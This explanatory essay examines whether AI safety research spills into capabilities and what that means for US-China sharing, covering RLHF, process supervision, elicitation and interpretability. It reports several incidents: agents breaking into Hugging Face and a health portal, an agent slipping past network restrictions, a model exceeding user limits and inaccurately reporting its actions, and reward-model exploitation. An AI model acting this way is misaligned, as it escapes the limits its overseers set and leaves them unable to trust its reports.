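# Capability spillover as a test for sharing AI safety research with rival states

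## What is capability spillover, and why does it matter between rival states?

Capability spillover occurs when research into making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer also makes them more capable, or more useful commercially or militarily. Some papers call it a capability externality. It becomes a political problem between states that compete over AI, above all the United States and China. Each has reason to want the other's systems to be safe, since the effects of an accident with a powerful system could spread beyond the country that built it. But a technique that prevents such accidents may also make a rival's systems more capable or useful, which each state has reason to avoid.

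Accidents that cross borders have already happened. In 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents, AI programs that pursue a task online without a person directing each step, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI, which was conducting a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia, unlike China, is an American ally. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if agents got into Chinese or American infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

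Suppose an American laboratory finds a training method that keeps agents inside the limits their operators set. Americans would be safer if Chinese laboratories used it too. But if an agent reliably stays within its instructions, a company can also give it more work, and an air force can use it for more of its planning.

Rival states have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The devices also did not make the weapons more powerful, whereas sharing AI safety research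 might improve a rival's AI capabilities.

### Safety research and capabilities

Safety research is technical work intended to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or to show how likely harm is. Capabilities are what an AI system can do across tasks, whether or not its makers want it to. Because safety research is defined by its intent and capabilities by what the system can do, the same work can easily count as safety research and also increase capabilities.

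Suppose a chatbot invents drug doses, and its developer trains it to check each answer against a reference and to admit when it finds none. Patients who ask it about their pills are safer. The chatbot is also worth more to a pharmacy chain, and the same training would make it worth more to a law firm or an intelligence agency, though the developer had none of them in mind. Papers usually cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, as the example of capability spillover.

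People disagree about where safety ends and capability begins. One engineer will call the chatbot's new caution a safety property, another will call it accuracy, which customers pay for, and no measurement can settle the disagreement. The definition affects how much spillover people find. If reliability counts as a capability, most successful safety research produces spillover. There is much less spillover if only new abilities count, such as writing a working cyberattack that the model could not write before.

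Bucknall and colleagues take the wider view of spillover, which includes cases where safety and capability rise together and cases where developers can repurpose a safety result to make a system fitter for deployment. The wider view is the right one for a question about rival states, because a general or a chief executive gains from a dependable system even if it can do nothing new. But under this view, so much research has some spillover that decisions about what to share must also depend on how large the spillover is and who benefits.

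### Frontier advance and differential advance

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two concerns that arguments about sharing often conflate. Cooperation might raise the best capabilities available anywhere (a frontier advance), or it might help a rival catch up with or pass the state that shares (a differential advance).

A technique can change the capability frontier and the gap between rival states by different amounts. If the leading state has a capability score of 100 and its rival has 80, the frontier is 100 and the gap is 20. When a technique adds *a* points to the leader's score and *b* to the rival's, the frontier rises by *a* and the gap changes by *a* − *b*, as long as the leader stays ahead.

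- The two states develop something new together, and it adds 10 points to each. The frontier moves to 110 and the gap is still 20. This is frontier advance alone.
- The leader hands over a technique that its own laboratories already use, and the rival gains 10. The frontier does not move, but the gap halves. This is differential advance alone.
- The technique pays off best for whoever owns the most computing power, and adds 10 to the leader and 5 to the rival. The frontier rises and the gap widens to 25, so here it is the follower who has grounds to hesitate.

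Real capabilities do not fit on one scale, and a rival may care far more about cyber operations than about an average across capabilities. The arithmetic still explains why a government may fear one kind of advance but not the other. People who think very capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, including their own country's, fear frontier advance. The American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari takes roughly this position. In November 2026, VOA reported that she had called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. An unchanged gap does not reassure someone who holds that view if both sides are closer to building dangerous AI.

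A government that sees its lead as its protection worries instead that the gap will close. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for Washington on much of its AI business with Beijing, said in the same month that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view, a frontier advance is welcome as long as Americans get there first. The two fears can also combine. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a state may dislike a shared frontier advance because it would have preferred to benefit alone.

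Frontier advance can be a reason not to do a piece of research even for a state working alone, as the same paper notes, so it is not really a problem about rivals. If the sharing state's own laboratories already use a technique, most of its effect on the frontier has already happened. Sharing it then raises the narrower question of what the rival gains, compared with what it would soon have worked out for itself.

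The differential gain need not come from the safety result, either. Joint work can require one side to give the other knowledge or resources, computing time for instance, and these may be worth more to the rival than the finding. A harmless result can therefore reach a rival by a costly route. (Bucknall and colleagues treat leaked secrets and sabotage as separate risks, which can arise even where no capability spills over.)

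### How a technique reaches a rival

Open publication gives the sharer the least control. Authors can choose what to publish and when, but they cannot then withdraw it or choose who reads it, so a method published to help allies is available to everyone.

Researchers who co-author a paper can at least choose their partner and topic. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and AI safety is among their subjects. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign collaborators for Americans, but that most AI safety research is still by Americans with no foreign co-author. National guidance typically tells academics to look into a collaborator's military links, check names against sanctions lists and consult the US list of goods and software under export control. These checks don't stop collaborators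 from picking up unwritten know-how as they work side by side, and the joint paper is usually published openly anyway.

Companies share technology through joint ventures and foreign laboratories, where contracts and government investment review give them some control. Microsoft's research laboratory in China, which Bill Gates set up in 1998, shows the limits of that control. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, went on to found 01.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open models. In 2015 a team at the laboratory under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers and advanced the state of the art for everyone. Although none of this was safety research, safety knowledge would also spread when researchers change jobs.

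Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts of different states. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since October 2019, and each side has issued three reports on AI terminology, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Another series brought former officials, academics and industry experts to Beijing in October 2025 for off-the-record discussions on topics including semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Participants decide what they say and cannot commit their governments. These talks typically produce agreed vocabulary, which carries little spillover, but a frank technical conversation over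 dinner could carry more and would leave no record.

Official exchange gives the sharer the most control. Governments can choose the recipient and the level of detail, and can ask for something in return. They can also limit themselves to what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, in which each side pursues an agreed goal separately and neither has to share techniques, and avoid collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. But once a government has explained a method, it can't control what the other side's engineers do with it.

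Across these channels, existing checks mostly concern the partner and the broad field of research. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few checks deal with the particular technology, and they describe governments' management of such risks between themselves as opaque. A researcher whose collaborator passes every check may still have no way to judge whether the technique itself would help the collaborator's country build stronger systems.

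### The official talks of 2026

AI first came up at a US-Chinese summit in 2023. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then stopped for two years. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

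At their next summit, in Washington in September, the presidents agreed to hold the dialogue, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a channel through which each government could alert the other to serious AI incidents. The White House named the dialogue after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for the technology, while China's foreign ministry kept to "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

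Bessent added a third item in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

These items differ in how much capability they could spill over. An incident alert can be a bare warning that an agent has escaped and where it was last active. But explaining how it escaped may mean describing the system, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how sensitive information is protected. Testing practices raise the spillover problem more directly. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to specify what such help consists of, and a developer can use a test to train a model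 as well as to measure it. The risk depends largely on whether "best practices" means a schedule of who tests what and when, or the tests themselves. Bessent did not say which he meant in the speech as reported. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and proposes that the official dialogue find a way to share AI research, which would raise the spillover question directly.

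Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, without saying what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Bessent's wording changed during the interview from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", which are very different commitments, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. A rule about who gives the order transfers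 no technique, so it carries little risk of capability spillover. AsiaOne's account of the interview does not mention exchanging testing practices.

American reluctance is mostly about differential advance. VOA reported that Trump has made clear he does not want to share the country's technological lead, and the experts it consulted expected incident notification but no technical cooperation. Analysts disagree about how the size of the lead affects the talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions. Both can be right, because a government that feels safely ahead risks less by making concessions than one whose rival is close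 behind.

### The view from China

Americans worry that sharing safety techniques will strengthen China, while some Chinese commentators doubt that Washington's aim is safety. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in the September talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after it signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected Washington to further tighten its controls on Chinese AI. The suspicion has some logic, because limits agreed in the name of safety can lock in the current ranking, which hurts a follower more than a leader.

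American policy adds to the suspicion. On November 16, three days before Xi received Trump, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). After the September summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had already warned against an "iron curtain" around AI, in an interview summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He also said that the first round of the new dialogue took place during Xi's visit, and that the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together.

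Xi has nonetheless acknowledged the danger, telling Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. A few days earlier *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The article does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the track II talks with Brookings, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Her argument does not require either side to trust the other first, but they must find things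 they can exchange without feeding the competition. For safety techniques, that depends on whether anyone can tell in advance how much will spill over into capabilities.

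## How can safety research make AI systems more capable?

Safety research can make AI systems more capable in at least five ways. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes three of them. Some techniques improve both safety and capabilities directly, developers can repurpose others, and some findings give engineers ideas for better systems. In addition, a technique can allow a developer to release a product it was holding back, and capabilities researchers can use tools built for safety research. These routes differ in how soon the gain appears, whether the researcher could foresee it, and whether a rival needs the full method or only the idea.

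### Direct gain

Some safety techniques make a model better at its tasks. Process supervision, like RLHF, is a well-documented example. It rewards correct reasoning steps rather than correct final answers. If developers reward a model only for its answers, it may learn to reach them by faulty reasoning. Rewarding each step should keep the model to reasoning that people can follow and would endorse.

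Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested at OpenAI whether this also produces better mathematics. A model based on GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The researchers used about 800,000 of these labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate the probability *p* that a step is correct. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities for its *n* steps:

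score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Five steps at 0.95 each multiply to a score of 0.77. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16, so one bad step gives a solution a low score even when the final answer is right.

The GPT-4-based model then wrote many solutions to each of 500 problems that the researchers had kept out of training, and the reward model picked the one it rated highest. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time. On recent science and maths exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, its picks from 100 attempts were right 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers scored 63.8% on these exams, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

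An alignment tax is the capability developers give up, or the extra cost they bear, to make a system safer. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. But they measured only the improvement in performance and argued for the improvement in safety on general grounds. They also improved how solutions were chosen rather than the model that wrote them, and they did not know how far the result would hold outside mathematics.

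The gain appeared in the same experiments that tested the technique, and the researchers welcomed it because they thought it would encourage other developers to adopt a safer method. An earlier study had suggested there would be little spillover. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on each step and feedback on only the final answer worked about equally well on school-level maths. Lightman and colleagues think their result differed because they used far more step-by-step feedback.

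A rival's needs have changed since then. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated that step-level feedback improved performance on one maths benchmark as much as using eight times the training compute would, at about 0.001% of the original training cost. They worked from other people's published results and do not put much confidence in any single estimate. Their cost figure leaves out the extensive human labour of labelling, which was the expensive part. OpenAI published all the labels, so anyone could use them for free.

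Later researchers reduced the need for such labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes earlier work that generated them automatically or used formal verification tools instead of people. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a whole solution is right, which also makes it better at checking the steps. A competent laboratory could now start from the idea alone, though it would still have work to do. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly against a step-scoring reward model can learn to exploit its errors instead of reasoning better.

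### Removing an obstacle to release

A technique can also be valuable without raising any benchmark score. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services when that was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

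Suppose a safety researcher had found a training method that kept the model within its authorised scope and made its reports accurate. The model would have gained no new skill, but OpenAI could have sold it in October. A crude fix, such as making the model ask permission at every turn, would have been worth much less because the model would have stayed in scope but got little done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The researcher's method would also have had to preserve the persistence that OpenAI had just achieved.

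Safety work can remove obstacles to developing AI systems as well as to releasing them. After another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems while it investigated. Better containment software might have prevented or shortened the pause without any change to the models.

Researchers can easily foresee this kind of gain when a developer has announced what is holding a model back. The gain comes as soon as the developer has applied the fix and repeated its tests, which may take weeks. How much a rival gains depends on its own obstacles. A Chinese laboratory with the same problem and an equally strict standard for release could launch a model it would not otherwise have released. A laboratory that would have released the model anyway would get a better product but no earlier launch, and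 one whose agents were too weak to overreach would gain little for now.

The idea of keeping agents within bounds would help a rival very little by itself, because every developer already wants to do this. Developers lack a method that works, so a rival would need the details, such as what the training examples looked like and how the developer rewarded an agent for stopping to ask.

### Drawing out and measuring abilities

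Safety testers try to find the most that a model can do, since a test that underestimates the model could miss a danger. They use elicitation, meaning prompts, tools or light training that draw out abilities the model already has. Britain's AI Security Institute gives its testers a checklist for designing prompts and scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and work in stages). *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release. Anything that helps a tester get more out of a model will usually help a paying customer do the same.

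The best-known example shows how large the effect can be, though it did not come from safety research. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reports that, without changing the model, adding the words "Let's think step by step" before its answer raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on another set, GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues estimate that asking for step-by-step reasoning improves results on many benchmarks as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold. The technique needs no training, but each answer takes about ten times as much compute to produce.

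A prompt takes effect as soon as someone types it, and the tester sees the gain at once because the test measures performance. A rival needs only the general idea to benefit. Six months after Kojima's paper, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) described an automated search for better wording. The search found a longer phrase that raised accuracy on MultiArith to 82.0%, compared with 57.5% for "Let's think" alone. A laboratory that had heard only that models do better when told to think first would have got much of the benefit immediately, and could have searched for the rest.

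Scaffolds take longer to copy, but they can matter just as much. The SWE-bench benchmark measures how well models fix real faults in open-source software, using tests the models cannot see to check their repairs. On a smaller version, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

Tests of dangerous skills can double as training material because both testing and reinforcement learning require tasks and a way to grade the answers. RAND gives the example of an evaluation that measures whether a model can help with offensive cyber operations.

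SWE-bench is a milder example. OpenAI adapted the academic benchmark to measure how well models could act on their own, as one of the tests in its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities. Software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for faults, and OpenAI published a cleaned-up set of 500 in August 2024. AI companies then began routinely reporting their scores on it when they launched models. This turned a measure of risk into a selling point and gave every company a reason to raise its score.

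In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained that every leading model OpenAI had checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. The tasks came from public code that many developers use for training, so this does not prove that anyone deliberately trained on the test.

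A test's author can foresee that someone may train a model on it. The gain in capability would appear after the next round of training. To train on the test, a rival needs its tasks and grading software, or the expertise to write its own. If the rival learns only which skills the test covers, it knows what to train for but has no training material.

### Scientific insight

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Its main purpose is safety, since people who understand how a model reaches its outputs can better judge whether to trust it. But understanding how a model works can also help engineers build a better one.

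Such research has found induction heads, for example. These are components of the transformer, the design behind most language models, and they continue patterns that occurred earlier in a text. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" a more likely next word. This ability resembles associative recall, in which a model is given pairs such as A with 3 and B with 7, and must answer 3 when A appears again.

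Transformers recall earlier text by comparing each word with all the words before it, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Engineers looking for a design that needs less computation can use a small recall task to test whether it can still do this before they pay to train a large model. If the design fails, they know to repair its recall.

According to RAND, discoveries in mechanistic interpretability have "in a few cases" inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems. The resulting systems were more efficient but no safer. RAND points out that efficiency most helps developers with fewer resources, including Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips because of export controls.

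RAND does not name the designs. H3 and Hyena, two alternatives to the standard transformer, are likely candidates because of their connection with induction heads and associative recall. It is harder to establish how much safety research influenced them. Any language model needs memory, so engineers might test for recall without having read an interpretability paper. The gain counts as spillover only if the interpretability finding changed what they built. Scientific insight is a plausible route to spillover, but the evidence for it is weaker than for process supervision or elicitation.

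The slowest route, and the hardest to foresee, is for a safety finding to inspire the design of a new system. Another team has to notice the finding, think of a use for it, and build and train the system, which can take months or years. An interpretability researcher may know that explanations of how models work are useful to engineers, but not which explanation will matter or to whom. The researcher could therefore reveal an important idea in casual conversation without realising that it was worth protecting. The idea is all a rival would need, because the leading Chinese laboratories already have the skilled engineers to turn it into a working design.

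### Shared tools

Safety researchers need software, computing power and, increasingly, AI agents that run experiments for them. All of these have uses beyond safety. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes a team of such agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner built during a fellowship at the American AI company Anthropic. They built it to see whether the agents could correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear.

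Five agents, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on several safety benchmarks, and the agent posted it where the others could read it. Then it tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method had closed:

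share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic reported that on deception they closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for methods proposed by experienced safety researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

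The corrected models were no more capable in general, and all ten became worse at following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues had a check meant to reject methods that damaged capabilities, but it could not reliably distinguish drops of that size from chance. The methods that the agents found may therefore carry an ordinary alignment tax.

The spillover comes from the agents and the software around them. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks with coding or hacking benchmarks, the same loop would search for ways to raise those scores. It might even work better, because the loop depends on quick feedback. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. This use is easy to foresee and would take little time to start, since Anthropic has published the software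 for others to build on.

However, it may add little to what capabilities researchers already have. Anthropic wrote in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) that leading models were already contributing to the development of their successors, and asked whether they could help alignment researchers as much. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue that one more package of shared infrastructure may make little difference because so much infrastructure already exists. They add that when two states use the same system, each can more easily notice what the other is doing with it, so neither is likely to gain a large advantage unobserved.

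A description of a tool may be nearly as useful to a rival as the code. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, the agents did worse without the earlier research or without one another's results, although each comparison used only one run. A competent team could rebuild both features from the paper, but it would also need an agent roughly as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which the paper would not enable it to build. Shared computing power gives a rival no idea to copy, so the rival gains only while it has access to the machines.

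### Work with no apparent route

Some safety work neither changes a system nor teaches anyone how to build one. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of methods for proving how much computing power a developer used in a training run, which only confirm a claim about a model. They also see little risk in protocols that record what all parties already know, or in a common definition of an AI incident. RAND suggests discussing frameworks for managing risk, thresholds at which a dangerous ability should cause more concern, and how to run a safety institute. The United States might even learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations at the time required it in some form.

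The details of safety research can still help developers make AI systems more capable. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, might uncover properties of a model that its developers did not know about. A protocol can require developers to keep agents within their authorised scope without revealing any technique, but if it explains how to train agents to do this, it reveals the technique that OpenAI needed for GPT-6.1 Astra.

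Spillover is also easier to rule out for some kinds of work than for others. Officials can read an incident-reporting form and see that it contains no technique. An interpretability researcher may see no way to use a finding to build better models, but that is weaker evidence, because an engineer in another laboratory may think of one first.

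## What did RLHF do for capabilities, and would it have happened anyway?

Researchers who were worried about dangerous AI developed RLHF, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. The method made language models much more useful to ordinary people but hardly changed the models' exam scores. Whether it also brought powerful AI closer depends on what other developers would have done without it. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, argued about this in 2023 with Oliver Habryka, a critic of that work.

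### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting model writes fluently but often doesn't do what the user asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, its 2020 model, for a story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, wrote the story.

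*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or imitation learning, and a developer can stop there.

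Next, the contractors compared answers. For each prompt they saw between four and nine answers written by the models, and ranked them from best to worst. Ranking *K* answers gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*). For each pair, the training minimises

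loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

where *y*₁ is the answer the contractor preferred and *y*₂ is the other one. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the average loss, so the reward model comes to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people choose. It can only be as consistent as they are, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

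In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model from the first step answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is an imperfect copy of people's judgement, and a language model under enough pressure will find answers that score well but that nobody would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

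adjusted score = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log(*P*new(*y*|*x*) / *P*start(*y*|*x*))

*P*new is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, *P*start is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as at the start loses 0.23 points, so it is worth producing only if the reward model scores it at least that much higher than the alternatives.

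### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF began with robots and video games. Reinforcement learning had worked well where programmers could write down the reward, such as the score in a game, but nobody knows how to write a reward formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. With a crude formula, a system may earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues linked this problem to fears that AI systems would pursue goals different from ours in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

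Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from their choices, and the system trained on the reward model's scores. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, which took them between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. The system learned most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games from this feedback, without seeing the real score. On some tasks it did better than a system trained on the real score. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

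*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) presents basic RLHF as a step toward methods in which AI helps people judge the actions of very capable systems, because people will struggle to judge them alone. All these methods involve learning from expensive human evaluations, which most machine learning researchers Christiano had talked to before 2017 considered impractical. He built the basic version so that researchers could work on its deeper failures.

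Christiano expected to apply RLHF to language models by the first half of 2018, but an early prototype did not look good enough to scale up. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. The team then applied the method to summarising text, publishing the work in 2020, and by Christiano's account polished it until it seemed ready for use in products. Some members of the team went on to apply it to products, which led to InstructGPT.

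Ouyang and colleagues said they wanted models to act in line with users' intentions, including unstated ones such as being truthful and harmless. They also wanted a low alignment tax, because developers may not adopt a technique that makes their models worse. On this reasoning, making models more useful was part of making them safe, so they had no reason to treat spillover as an unwanted side effect.

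OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), ChatGPT was a version of a newer model, GPT-3.5, with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF added. Two months after its release, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

### What RLHF changed

OpenAI tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, on requests from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable.) When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples of what to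 do. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Customers had written many of the test prompts for a model that follows instructions, which could have favoured InstructGPT. But the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

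All this took little computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day). GPT-3 had used 3,640, so RLHF added less than 2% to the computation. This comparison leaves out the cost of the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short outside commentary from soon after publication, suggested that even people focused purely on capabilities should take an interest.

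It would be wrong to conclude that RLHF made a small model as able as one a hundred times larger. The contractors judged how well each answer served a request, and a model can fail that test because it doesn't realise what the user is asking for. (A compute-equivalent gain, the growth in training compute that would give the same improvement, likewise depends on which improvement someone chooses to measure.)

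RLHF initially lowered GPT-3's scores on standard benchmarks for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. OpenAI reversed much of the decline by mixing some of the original next-word training into the reinforcement learning. Scores improved on every benchmark, rising above GPT-3's on HellaSwag but remaining below on the other three. Raising β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, did not work as well. Contractors liked the model about as much with the added training as without it, so they were evidently judging something other than what the benchmarks measured.

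The effect of RLHF on capabilities depended on model size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that RLHF severely reduced small models' benchmark scores, a loss known as an alignment tax. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher on most benchmarks after RLHF when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also included worked examples, RLHF made no difference to the large models' scores. One explanation is that the examples and RLHF both show the model what kind of answer the questioner wants.

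RLHF also made models that Anthropic had already trained on code better at programming, although the human feedback was about ordinary conversation. Bai and colleagues suspected that these models had become better at following instructions in general. They warned that researchers who tested only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones, because anyone who measured spillover from RLHF on a small model would have recorded a loss of capability.

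OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the clearest test of raw ability. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF.

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Law school admission test | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Advanced Placement biology | 98.3% | 96.7% |
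| SAT mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| Advanced Placement art history | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| Average of all exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |

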